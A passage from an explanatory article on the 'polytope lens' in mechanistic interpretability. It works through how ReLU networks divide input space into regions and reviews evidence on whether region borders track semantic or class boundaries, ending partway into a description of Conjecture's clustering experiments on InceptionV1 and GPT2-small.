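# Do polytope boundaries in ReLU networks follow semantic boundaries, and are the regions monosemantic?

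## ReLU regions, their borders and the claim about meaning

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) network is a neural network whose neurons output zero when they receive a negative signal and pass positive signals on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of its possible inputs into a very large number of flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within each region, the network only multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

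In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) at the AI safety company Conjecture argued that groups of neighbouring regions each carry one meaning, such as a type of animal or an emotional state. They also argued that the borders between regions are closer together where meaning changes.

The proposal belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain step by step how a trained network turns its input into its output. Such an explanation needs a basic unit, which is ideally monosemantic, meaning that it has one meaning by some stated standard. A unit with several unrelated meanings is polysemantic. The choice of standard matters because a semantic boundary between two images may be a difference in class label or a difference that a person would describe in words, and these may not agree.

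### Neurons, patterns and regions

A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias. The total, w·x + b, is its pre-activation, and its output is the larger of that number and zero. The neuron is on when the pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. The points where the pre-activation is zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the neuron's input space. With two inputs it is a line, and with three it is a plane. The weights set the tilt of this surface and the bias shifts it away from the origin.

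The activation pattern of an input is the list of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on. A region is the set of inputs that share the same pattern, and a border is a surface between two regions, where one neuron's pre-activation is zero.

A network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. Let the pre-activations be x + y + 1 and x + y, and let the output be 2·ReLU(x + y + 1) − 3·ReLU(x + y) − 1. This is a variant of a network that Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, used to illustrate the exclusive-or problem, where the output should be 1 if the two inputs differ and −1 if they are equal (each input being 1 or −1). The network has three regions:

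| Where | Activation pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ −1 | [0, 0] | −1 |
| −1 < x + y ≤ 0 | [1, 0] | 2x + 2y + 1 |
| x + y > 0 | [1, 1] | −x − y + 1 |

Each formula in the last column comes from deleting the neurons that are off and simplifying what remains. The pattern [0, 1] never occurs, because it would require x + y to be both above 0 and at or below −1. The decision boundary, where the output changes sign and the network's answer flips, lies at x + y = −1/2 and x + y = 1, and neither line is a border between regions.

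The same deletion works for a network of any size. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, write the network's matrix as W₂ diag(A) W₁. Here W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices, and diag(A) has the activation pattern on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The zeros in the pattern remove the neurons that are off. A deeper network has one such diagonal matrix for each hidden layer, and biases add a vector. The pattern does not change within a region, so the network applies a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector there, which makes it an affine map.

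This also explains why the regions have flat sides. Once the pattern is fixed, every neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so the region is the solution set of linear inequalities, one for each neuron. Such a set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that activation regions are convex in ReLU networks of any depth. They also distinguish activation regions from linear regions, the larger areas on which the output follows a single formula. For instance, if a whole layer is off, switching neurons in earlier layers doesn't change the output, so many activation regions merge into one linear region.

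Most conceivable patterns never occur. Eight neurons have 2⁸ = 256 conceivable patterns, but eight lines cut a plane into at most 37 pieces, as the trading firm Jane Street notes in a post. In general, m hyperplanes in n dimensions make at most C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n) pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m; for eight lines that is 1 + 8 + 28. Deep networks can exceed this count, but Hanin and Rolnick showed that at initialisation the average number of regions grows no faster than (cN)ⁿ, where c is a constant, N is the number of neurons and n is the input dimension. They found that the number changed little during training. Images have a thousand or more input dimensions, so the total is still far too large to list.

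### Borders in deeper layers

First-layer neurons have straight borders, but the borders of later neurons bend where they cross those of earlier neurons. For example, let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(y) be first-layer neurons, and let r be a second-layer neuron with pre-activation p + q − 1. Where x and y are both positive, the border of r is the diagonal line x + y = 1. Where only x is negative, p is 0 and the border is the horizontal line y = 1. Where only y is negative, q is 0 and the border is the vertical line x = 1. Where both are negative, r is always off. The border of r therefore bends twice, at the border of p (x = 0) and at the border of q (y = 0).

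The zero line of r can turn only where it crosses a first-layer border. Within a first-layer region, the outputs of p and q are affine functions of the input, so the pre-activation of r is affine too and its zero line is straight. Across a border, the affine function changes and the line takes a new slope, but it does not break because ReLU is continuous. Hanin and Rolnick state the general rule that, for almost all settings of the weights, the border of a neuron in any later layer lies on a single hyperplane inside each region of the earlier layers. They call these surfaces "bent hyperplanes".

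The construction can start at any layer, not only at the network's input, because a layer's outputs are also a list of numbers and therefore a point in that layer's activation space. Black and colleagues start at a layer inside the network and record the state of every neuron from there to the output, which divides that layer's activation space into regions. One of their main cases is inception5a, a late layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, whose input space has 832 × 7 × 7 = 40,768 dimensions. An earlier starting layer means more neurons and therefore more borders.

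The regions depend on which neurons the pattern includes. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, distinguish the division made by all layers together from the division made by a single later layer. In input space, the pieces of a single-layer division need not be convex or even connected, and the network may apply different affine maps within one piece. For example, a pattern that records only neuron r gives a non-convex piece, because r is on at (−5, 2) and at (2, −5) but off halfway between them. Researchers often record only one layer to keep patterns short, but inputs that share such a pattern may lie in different regions in the strict sense.

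Many language models use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Black and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the borders curved or blurred. They also leave open how to treat attention, the mechanism that lets activations at different positions in a text multiply one another.

The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons whose state differs. With the neurons in the order p, q, r, the point (0.3, 0.3) has the pattern [1, 1, 0] and the point (−0.3, 1.1) has the pattern [0, 1, 1]. The states of p and r differ, so the Hamming distance is 2. The border density is the Hamming distance divided by the straight-line distance between the points. These points are exactly 1 apart, so the density is 2 per unit of length. Black and colleagues use the density because points that are far apart tend to have more borders between them in any case.

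The Hamming distance is a lower bound on the number of borders crossed on the straight line between two points. Each neuron whose state differs between the points must switch at least once along the line, but a bent border can cross the line twice. On the line from (−5, 2) to (2, −5), neuron r turns off and then on again, so its two crossings don't add to the Hamming distance.

### Earlier work on activation patterns

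The idea that a ReLU network is a patchwork of linear models predates its use in interpretability. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) considered neurons without biases and data on the surface of a sphere. Each neuron then corresponds to a plane through the sphere's centre. In a space with enough dimensions, N neurons can create 2^N regions, each with a different linear model. Nair and Hinton were interested in how few neurons this requires. If a standard mixture model needs N components to describe images of single digits, it needs N² to describe images of independent pairs. A ReLU layer can supply the additional local models with only a proportional increase in neurons.

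In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) treated the neurons that are on for a given input as a small network, and hypothesised that similar small networks respond to similar inputs. To test this, they recorded which neurons in the last hidden layer were on as a string of bits, and found that the strings from a network trained on handwritten digits clustered by digit. The idea that groups of similar activation patterns share a meaning was therefore in print eight years before Conjecture's paper.

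Balestriero and Baraniuk supplied the mathematical vocabulary by describing a ReLU layer as a set of splines, which are functions made of simple pieces that join up. ReLU outputs the larger of two affine functions, zero and the pre-activation, so these splines are of the "maximum of affine functions" type, and the weights and biases alone determine where the pieces meet. Balestriero and Baraniuk compared the resulting division of space to vector quantization, a compression method that replaces each signal with the code of the cell it falls into, and they used these codes to build a measure of distance between images. Black and colleagues rely heavily on this account and call an activation pattern a "spline code".

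### Neurons, directions and superposition

Most interpretability researchers at the time worked with other units. The simplest is the single neuron, but many neurons appear polysemantic. Black and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. The case against neurons is less settled than in 2022. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in a language model's MLP (non-attention) layers are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train to break activations into more interpretable parts.

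The main alternative is the feature direction, a direction in activation space that stands for one concept wherever it occurs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out this view. If features f₁, f₂, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the layer's activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction for one feature. The direction of each term identifies the concept, and its length gives the intensity. A neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis of the space.

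A layer with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that, when features are rare, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, which means that an active feature also changes the readings for other features. For example, a network can represent five features in two dimensions by arranging their directions as a regular pentagon. If the directions have length 1 and one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of about −0.31 removes the positive ones. The network can then read out the right feature, at reduced strength, as long as few features are active together.

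The pentagon is itself a polytope, and Elhage and colleagues discuss a family of such shapes, including tetrahedra, but these differ from the regions of a ReLU network. The pentagon's corners are feature directions, given by the columns of a weight matrix, and its shape describes how those directions repel one another. A ReLU region is a set of inputs that receive the same affine map.

Black and colleagues accepted much of the directions view but saw two gaps in it. One comes from superposition. When directions overlap, some of them must respond to several features, and the network uses thresholds to separate those features. A description based only on directions omits the thresholds.

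The other gap concerns scale. In a linear network, doubling a layer's activations doubles every class score and leaves their order unchanged. In a ReLU network, doubling may switch later neurons on or off, which changes the directions in later layers and possibly the answer. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah. This effect requires biases. Nair and Hinton had noted that if all biases are zero, scaling an image by a positive factor cannot switch any neuron. Every border then passes through the origin, and a ray from the origin never leaves its region. With biases, a direction can be trusted only over some range of lengths, and the directions view does not specify that range.

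### Groups of regions and the three predictions

Regions looked like a way to fill both gaps because their borders show exactly where thresholds switch, but there are far too many regions to interpret one at a time. Black and colleagues therefore treated "a group of nearby polytopes that implement similar transformations" as the unit of meaning, comparing single polytopes to atoms and groups to molecules. Their term "polytope region" refers to such a group, not a single region, which can be misleading.

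They group regions because two regions on either side of a border differ in the state of a single neuron. Crossing the border adds or removes only what passes through that neuron. In the exclusive-or network, crossing the line x + y = 0 adds only the term −3(x + y). If no neuron has unusually large weights, regions with similar patterns should on average apply similar affine maps, so the Hamming distance between patterns should track the difference between maps. Black and colleagues also assume that if a network transforms similar representations in similar ways, those representations probably mean similar things. A network could then treat two inputs the same way by sending them to nearby regions.

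This picture keeps feature directions but makes them local. Vectors in nearby regions usually point in similar directions, and Black and colleagues hold that the two views are identical inside one region. However, a direction that represents a feature in one region is no longer guaranteed to represent it across the whole space. They were unsure whether the benefit outweighed this loss, and conceded that the regions would add little if networks mainly use linear representations.

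They drew three predictions from the idea:

1. "Polysemantic directions overlap with multiple monosemantic polytope regions." A direction that seems to have several meanings passes through several region groups, each with one meaning. In mathematical terms, each of these groups has a non-zero inner product with the direction.
2. "Polytope boundaries reflect semantic boundaries." Training places more borders between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. More generally, borders are denser between distinct features than between similar ones.
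3. "Polytopes define when feature-directions are on- and off-distribution." Dense borders mark where a feature direction stops being valid. If one lengthens or shortens an activation vector without turning it, the classifier's top class should tend to change as the vector crosses a dense band of borders.

Black and colleagues reported support for the predictions about region groups and border density, but only partial support for the scaling prediction. None of the three requires any single region to have its own meaning, or every border to separate two meanings. The density prediction compares averages, so it could hold even if most borders in a network separated nothing a person would notice.

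## What the geometry does and does not imply about meaning

Some arguments for expecting regions to follow meaning rely only on properties that every ReLU network has, whatever its weights. Others rely on how training changes the region boundaries, and only these can explain why the boundaries would line up with anything a network has learned.

### Reasons to expect alignment

Each region has one affine map, so a given change to the input has the same effect on the output anywhere in that region. Black and colleagues would therefore expect to find interpretable directions within a region that keep their meaning at every scale. Neighbouring regions usually have similar maps.

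The network applies the same affine map to every input in a region, but the outputs can still differ. For example, the map 2x sends 3 to 6 and −3 to −6. If the sign of the output decides the class, the two inputs get different classes.

Interference gives a stronger reason to expect boundaries between features. Black and colleagues imagine a neuron A that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and a neuron B that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron should respond only to cars. Suppose that A and B each output 1 when one of their features is present, and that the car neuron's pre-activation is A + B − 1.5. A car wheel activates both A and B, which gives 0.5, so the car neuron is on. A cat ear alone activates only A, which gives −0.5, so the car neuron is off. The boundary A + B = 1.5 separates car wheels from the other features, and training would favor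 putting it there because the neuron should respond only to cars.

Even this border matches the concept imperfectly. A picture with both a cat ear and a dog nose also gives 0.5 and switches the car neuron on. A faint wheel that raises A and B to only 0.7 each gives −0.1 and leaves the neuron off. The border matches the concept only if cat ears and dog noses rarely appear together and wheels usually activate A and B strongly.

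### Folding

Black and colleagues also appeal to linear separability. Two classes are linearly separable if a single hyperplane divides them. A classifier's output layer is affine, so it can separate the classes only if they are already linearly separable in the last hidden layer. Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, point out that affine maps cannot create separability, because they send straight lines to straight lines. The ReLUs must create it, and Keup and Helias argue that they do so mainly by folding the data into dimensions it did not previously occupy.

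For example, suppose the inputs lie on a line, with an inner class between −1 and 1 and an outer class on both sides of it. No single threshold separates them. Two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), send a positive x to the point (x, 0) and a negative x to the point (0, −x). This bends the line into a right angle at the origin. The inner class now lies near the corner, and the straight line where the two outputs add up to 1 separates it from the outer class.

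Keup and Helias used a two-dimensional example, a disc surrounded by a ring of the other class. Three hidden neurons folded the plane so that a flat cut separated all of the disc from 96.8% of the ring. When they allowed only two neurons per layer, which left no spare dimension, their solution took seven layers. They compare folding to a theorem that one straight cut can separate any straight-sided shapes drawn on a sheet of paper, once the paper is suitably folded.

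Black and colleagues infer that borders may concentrate around classes that need this treatment. The one-dimensional case supports only a weaker claim. Its only border is at x = 0, in the middle of the inner class, while the class changes at −1 and 1. The outer class lies on both sides of the border. Keup and Helias predict this arrangement. A neuron that makes a useful fold should respond weakly to the inner class and either strongly or not at all to the outer one, so its pre-activations for the outer class should form two clusters with a gap near zero.

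They tested the prediction on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained to classify poker hands. Before training, each class produced a roughly bell-shaped spread of pre-activations. After training, many neurons had two or more clusters for some classes, and the most common class changed close to the border. Silencing ten neurons with large gaps reduced accuracy considerably, while silencing ten with small gaps had little effect. Training had therefore moved some borders to useful positions relative to the classes, at least in small, fully connected networks. The poker data complicate the result because cards take discrete values, which can produce several clusters by themselves.

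Keup and Helias also measured the angle between each neuron's weights and the space the data occupied, but it did not distinguish the neurons with large gaps from the rest. One explanation they offer is that unnecessary folds into unused dimensions do no harm, so training may not penalise them. If so, a trained network can contain useful borders alongside many that serve no purpose.

### What changes at a border

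The effect of a single border can be worked out exactly. A network with one hidden layer and one output computes

f(x) = c + a₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + …

where wᵢ holds neuron i's input weights, bᵢ is its bias and aᵢ is its output weight. The gradient, which records how fast the output changes in each input direction, is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the neurons that are on. When neuron i switches on, the gradient changes by aᵢwᵢ, and nothing else in the sum changes.

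The output does not jump at a border. There, wᵢ·x + bᵢ is zero, so the neuron contributes nothing whether it counts as on or off. At a distance t beyond the border, it contributes aᵢ‖wᵢ‖t, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the weight vector. In the exclusive-or network, crossing x + y = 0 changes the gradient from (2, 2) to (−1, −1), but the formulas on both sides give 1 at the border. Two nearby inputs on opposite sides of a border therefore get almost the same scores, and their classes can differ only if the scores for those classes are nearly tied.

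The same reasoning extends to deep networks. With several outputs, the gradient becomes the Jacobian, a matrix that holds the rate of change of every output with respect to every input. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, use the chain rule to write the gradient as a product of weight matrices in which the rows of "off" neurons are zero. For several outputs and L hidden layers, the product is

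J = W_out D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

where the D's are the diagonal activation-pattern matrices introduced earlier. Crossing the border of one neuron changes one diagonal entry of one D from 0 to 1 or back. Everything to the right of that entry combines into a vector v, the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input. Everything to its left combines into a vector u, which lists how strongly each output depends on the neuron. If the neuron switches on, the change is

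J_on − J_off = u vᵀ

This is a rank-one matrix. It acts only on the part of an input change along v and moves the outputs only along u. In the one-layer network, v is wᵢ and u is the single number aᵢ. If two patterns differ in H neurons, switching those neurons one at a time in the formula shows that the two Jacobians differ by a matrix of rank at most H.

The Hamming distance therefore limits how many independent ways two maps can differ, but not the size of the difference. Black and colleagues suggest measuring that size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a single border this equals ‖u‖‖v‖. They assume that no neuron has unusually large weights, but this assumption has to concern the product. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, note that multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and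 dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The input weights can therefore be arbitrarily large without affecting the border or the maps beside it.

When u is zero, as when a whole later layer is off, crossing the border changes nothing. Borders can also cancel each other's effects. The slope of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.01) is 0 below 0, 1 between 0 and 0.01, and 0 again above 0.01. Crossing both borders changes the activation pattern by a Hamming distance of 2, but the slope ends up the same and the output rises by only 0.01. A dense band of borders can in principle consist largely of such pairs.

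### A decision boundary that runs through regions

A small classifier shows how far borders and classes can come apart. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), let the score be s = h₁ + h₂ − 1, and let an input belong to class A if s is positive and to class B otherwise. The borders are the two axes, and they divide the plane into four regions:

| Region | Activation pattern | Score | Gradient | Classes present |
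|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | [1, 1] | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (1, 1) | A and B, divided by x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | [1, 0] | x₁ − 1 | (1, 0) | A and B, divided by x₁ = 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | [0, 1] | x₂ − 1 | (0, 1) | A and B, divided by x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | [0, 0] | −1 | (0, 0) | B only |

The decision boundary has the same shape as the border of neuron r in the earlier example, with corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1). It passes through three of the four regions and bends at the two borders it crosses, but never runs along either of them.

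Each bend is 45 degrees, the angle between the gradients on its two sides, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1). *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that the bend in a decision boundary between adjacent regions equals the angle between the two flat pieces. The constant terms in the pieces' formulas do not affect this angle. For example, changing the score to h₁ + h₂ − 2 would move the corners to (2, 0) and (0, 2) but leave the bends at 45 degrees.

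Activation patterns are a poor guide to class here. The points (0.3, 0.3) and (3, 3) have the same pattern, but the first belongs to class B and the second to class A. The patterns of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) differ in both neurons, yet both points belong to class A and have the same score of 2.

Suppose the hidden layer stays the same but the score is s = h₁, with no constant subtracted. The score is zero wherever x₁ is zero or negative, so class A is the half-plane x₁ > 0, and its edge is exactly the first neuron's border. The second neuron's border still exists, but crossing it doesn't affect the score because that neuron's output weight is zero. The decision boundary matches the first border only when the constant is exactly zero. Subtracting 0.001 from the score moves the boundary to x₁ = 0.001, inside a region, and adding 0.001 puts every input in class A.

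Grigsby and Lindsey prove that such exact matches are exceptional. For a network with one output, all but finitely many thresholds give a decision boundary that cuts through the regions it meets instead of running along their borders. The exceptions are values that the network takes on pieces of the division where its output is constant, such as a region, an edge or a corner. In the four-region example, every constant piece has the score −1, so −1 is the only exceptional threshold, and it would make class B exactly the lower-left region. The result also covers a choice between two classes in a larger classifier, because the difference between their scores is itself a network with one output.

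This theorem rules out an exact match between decision boundaries and region borders, but the two can still be close. A decision boundary 0.001 away from a border would be aligned for any practical purpose, and how close they are in real classifiers has to be measured. The theorem also applies only to the final output, which no ReLU follows. If a network applied a ReLU to the score h₁ + h₂ − 1 and passed the result to another layer, the curve that separates A from B would be a border, as it was for neuron r. A concept that a network detects with a hidden neuron can therefore have a border along its edge, even though the final classes almost never do.

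### The objection from random networks

A commenter on the online post version of Conjecture's paper objected that any ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights. The existence of these regions therefore shows nothing about meaning. The further claim that they help explain what a network has learned needs its own support.

The exchange began with a question about normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes, and that polytopes matter only for what perfectly linear models cannot explain. The commenter answered that the directions view does not assume a linear network either. On that view, nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and the directions can be interpreted before and after each step.

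The objection refutes the arguments from shared maps and similar neighbours. The rank-one formula holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it is not evidence that training has given the regions a meaning. The objection does not apply to the arguments from interference and folding, because they imply that training will move borders to particular places. An untrained network is therefore a useful comparison, since it should lack that pattern.

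Counting all the borders is unlikely to reveal the difference. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that, at initialisation, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of neurons. They also trained networks on handwritten digits to 95–98% accuracy and counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training, then rose again, staying near its initial value throughout. The average distance from an input to the nearest border stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons.

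After a network has learned to classify digits well, these lines can thus cross about as many borders as they did before training. If training does align borders with meaning, it must do so mostly by moving them rather than adding more. Rolnick and Körding show that, under certain conditions, the positions of the borders determine the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to the order of the neurons and the rescaling described above. But this also holds for random networks, and Rolnick and Körding's recovery method worked on both trained and untrained networks.

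### How many neighbours a region has

Black and colleagues treat a group of neighbouring regions as the unit of meaning, so the number of neighbours a region has matters. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proved that the average number of neighbours per region in a fully connected network with d inputs is at most 2d, for almost all weights and any width or depth.

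Eight lines divide a plane into 37 regions if no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Each line crosses the other seven, which cut it into eight segments, so there are 64 segments in all. Each segment separates two regions, so a region has 128/37, or about 3.5, neighbours on average, which is below the limit of 4 for two inputs.

The average number of neighbours per region approaches 2d, where d is the number of inputs, as a one-layer network gets wider. In experiments it also rose towards 2d with depth. This is small compared with the total number of regions but large for anyone trying to group them. For a small digit image with 784 pixels, 2d is 1,568. A group containing one region and its immediate neighbours could therefore have more than 1,500 members, and going one border further could add over a million. The adjacency structure doesn't indicate where one group should stop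 and the next begin, so a clustering method or some outside standard of meaning has to determine that.

Gaines and Bi found that data occupy unusual regions. They trained networks on house prices, handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and listed the regions in each network or in its last few layers. Regions that contained training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours. They leave the cause open. It may be learning, but it may also be the size of the regions, since a large region is more likely to contain a data point and may also have more neighbours.

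A second pattern fits the claim about meaning better. In the two image classifiers, regions with data were unbounded (extending to infinity in some direction) more often than regions in general. In the house-price network, which predicts a number and has no classes to separate, they were unbounded less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier may concentrate its complexity between classes, where it has to draw the decision boundary, and leave the data in the outer regions. This would agree with Black and colleagues' prediction of denser borders between classes, but it is an interpretation, not a direct measurement of border density.

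Geometry alone does not determine whether polytope boundaries follow semantic boundaries. The output layer has no ReLU, so it adds no polytope boundaries. If we keep a trained network's hidden layers but replace its output weights with random numbers, the polytope boundaries stay where they were while the predicted classes change. The same regions are therefore compatible with many different divisions into classes, and experiments are needed to find out whether training aligns the two.

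## Grouping inputs by activation pattern

In the simplest experiments, researchers record the activation patterns of many inputs and check whether inputs with similar patterns have similar meanings. They usually judge meaning by class label, and sometimes by a description they give after looking at a group of inputs.

### Patterns that sort images by class

Srivastava and colleagues reported an early result of this kind, in which activation patterns clustered by digit. Their images came from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and each pattern covered the 1,000 neurons in the last of three hidden layers. They plotted the patterns of 10,000 test images in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar items close together. Some misclassified images, such as 4s classified as 9s, lay in the wrong digit's cluster.

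Patterns from the same layer of an untrained network had no visible structure, so training had produced the clusters. But patterns in the first hidden layer had some structure even before training, probably because images of the same digit share many pixels. Even random weights then activate many of the same neurons for those images. Clusters in an early layer can therefore reflect similarities between the images more than what the network has learned.

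t-SNE can make clusters look cleaner than they are, so a numerical test is more informative. Srivastava and colleagues used k-nearest neighbours, which gives an image the most common label among the labelled images with the closest patterns. This method made 158 errors on the 10,000 test images, while the network's output layer made 161. A pattern omits how strongly each neuron responds, so the on/off states alone carried nearly all the information needed to identify the digit.

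The geometry does not guarantee this result. A classifier's last hidden layer has to make the classes separable by flat cuts, but it can do so even when some points from different classes share an activation pattern, as in the four-region classifier described earlier.

Patterns were less informative on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, K-NN on patterns had an error rate of 11.4%, against 9.9% for the network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rates were 43.6% and 34.5%. The CIFAR networks used maxout neurons, which output the largest of several pre-activations, so these patterns recorded which one was largest. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a prediction counted as an error when the correct class was missing from the top five guesses. K-NN on one network's patterns had an error rate of 29.2%, against 19.2% for the network itself. With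 a better network, the rates were 20.4% and 13.5%. Srivastava and colleagues expected the gap to keep closing as networks improved.

### One training example per region

The last hidden layer gives only part of the full activation pattern. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) used the neurons of the whole network and examined how many training examples fall in each region. If n examples occupy m regions, the paper's "redundancy ratio" is (n − m)/n. The ratio is 0 when every example is in a different region and close to 1 when many examples share a few regions.

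The experiments used fully connected networks and five types of convolutional network trained on MNIST, and fully connected networks and four convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In almost every case the ratio was close to zero, meaning that nearly every region that contained a training example contained only one.

He and colleagues then tested whether examples of the same class had similar patterns, using K-NN and K-means. K-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters, K, by assigning each point to the nearest of K centres. It doesn't use class labels, so they set K to 10 and afterwards gave each cluster the digit label that produced the highest accuracy. The results for the convolutional networks on MNIST were:

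| Network | K-NN accuracy | K-means accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

In four of the networks, the patterns formed ten groups that matched the digits almost perfectly. In DenseNet-28, an image's closest neighbours nearly always showed the same digit, as its high K-NN score indicates, but the digits did not form ten compact groups. For example, if the patterns for one digit form two separate groups, K-means may use two centres for it, which forces two other digits to share a centre. The shared cluster can have only one label, so about a tenth of all images get the wrong one. Three such mergers would mislabel about 30% of the images, roughly DenseNet-28's shortfall, although He and colleagues do not identify the cause.

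Network width affected both the redundancy ratio and the accuracy of the simple algorithms. He and colleagues varied the width from 3 to 100 neurons in fully connected networks with one hidden layer. Three neurons allow at most 2³ = 8 patterns, so the 60,000 training images shared at most eight regions, and the redundancy ratio was nearly 1. At that width, the algorithms identified about 25% of the digits correctly. In the widest networks, the ratio was almost 0, and accuracy exceeded 90% for K-NN and reached about 70% for K-means.

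Random inputs gave a different result. He and colleagues gave MNIST-trained networks points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin. The redundancy ratio was above 0.8, meaning there were more than five points for every occupied region. They proposed that training shrinks the regions near real data and barely changes distant ones. To check, they measured how far regions extended along random directions, and found that regions containing digits tended to be shorter than regions containing random points.

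The difference in scale between the random points and the digits skews the redundancy comparison. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and a random point in a 784-dimensional ball of radius 1 has pixel values with a typical magnitude of about 0.036. A digit with 100 fully white pixels is at least 10 units from the origin. The random points are therefore much closer together than the digits, and would share regions more often even if all regions were the same size. The measured lengths are better evidence, though they also compare regions near the origin with regions further out. The lengths are also hard to reconcile with Gaines and Bi's finding that the data regions of image classifiers are unusually often unbounded, unless those regions extend infinitely in a few directions and are narrow in most others.

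An untrained fully connected network also gave almost every MNIST image its own region. Random borders are numerous enough to separate the images, so having one example per region is not a sign of learning. The simple algorithms were inaccurate before training and became more accurate as training went on. Their accuracy supports a link between patterns and classes, but the redundancy ratio does not.

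### Why single-input regions look pure

These results create a problem for any test of whether each region has one meaning. A natural measure is purity, the share of inputs that belong to the most common class in their region, but a region with only one input is automatically pure.

For example, suppose 1,000 inputs occupy 950 regions, of which 900 contain one input and 50 contain two. The redundancy ratio is then (1,000 − 950)/1,000 = 0.05. Now suppose the inputs belong to ten equally common classes and someone shuffles the labels at random, which removes any connection between regions and classes.

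The 900 inputs that are alone in their regions still match the most common class there. In a two-input region, both inputs match if their labels agree, which has a probability of about 1/10, and otherwise only one does. Each pair therefore has an expected 1 + 1/10 = 1.1 matches, or 55 for all 50 pairs. The expected purity is (900 + 55)/1,000 = 95.5%, even though the labels are random.

Purity in this example is at least 95%, because each of the 950 occupied regions contributes at least one match. In general, purity is at least m/n, which is 1 minus the redundancy ratio. A network with a redundancy ratio of 0.001 will have a purity of at least 99.9% for any set of labels.

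Only the regions with two inputs provide evidence. If the two labels agree in 45 of the 50 pairs, purity is 99.5%, four percentage points above the value for shuffled labels. But 90% of the pairs match, compared with about 10% by chance. Excluding inputs that are alone in their region makes the difference clear, although it leaves only a tenth of the data.

Shorter patterns reduce the problem because more inputs share them. He et al. examined single layers of CIFAR-10 networks with five hidden layers of 40 neurons each. Almost no images shared a first-layer pattern, and these patterns predicted class poorly. In later layers, more images shared patterns and the simple algorithms became more accurate. The last layer's patterns worked about as well as those of the whole network. However, inputs that share a last-layer pattern may still lie in different regions.

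### Clusters in InceptionV1 and GPT2-small

Black and colleagues grouped many regions together to avoid the problem of single-input regions. Their first prediction requires groups with a single meaning, so they searched for these using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that clusters densely packed points and leaves out isolated ones. They applied it to activation vectors from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small, and to activation patterns.

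Sharkey described the method in more detail in comments on the online version. For InceptionV1, each point consisted of all channel values at one fixed position in the image. For GPT2-small, the researchers took six evenly spaced tokens (words or parts of words) from each 1,024-token sequence, leaving out the first 100 tokens. Each point consisted of all 4 × 768 = 3,072 values for a token in an MLP layer.

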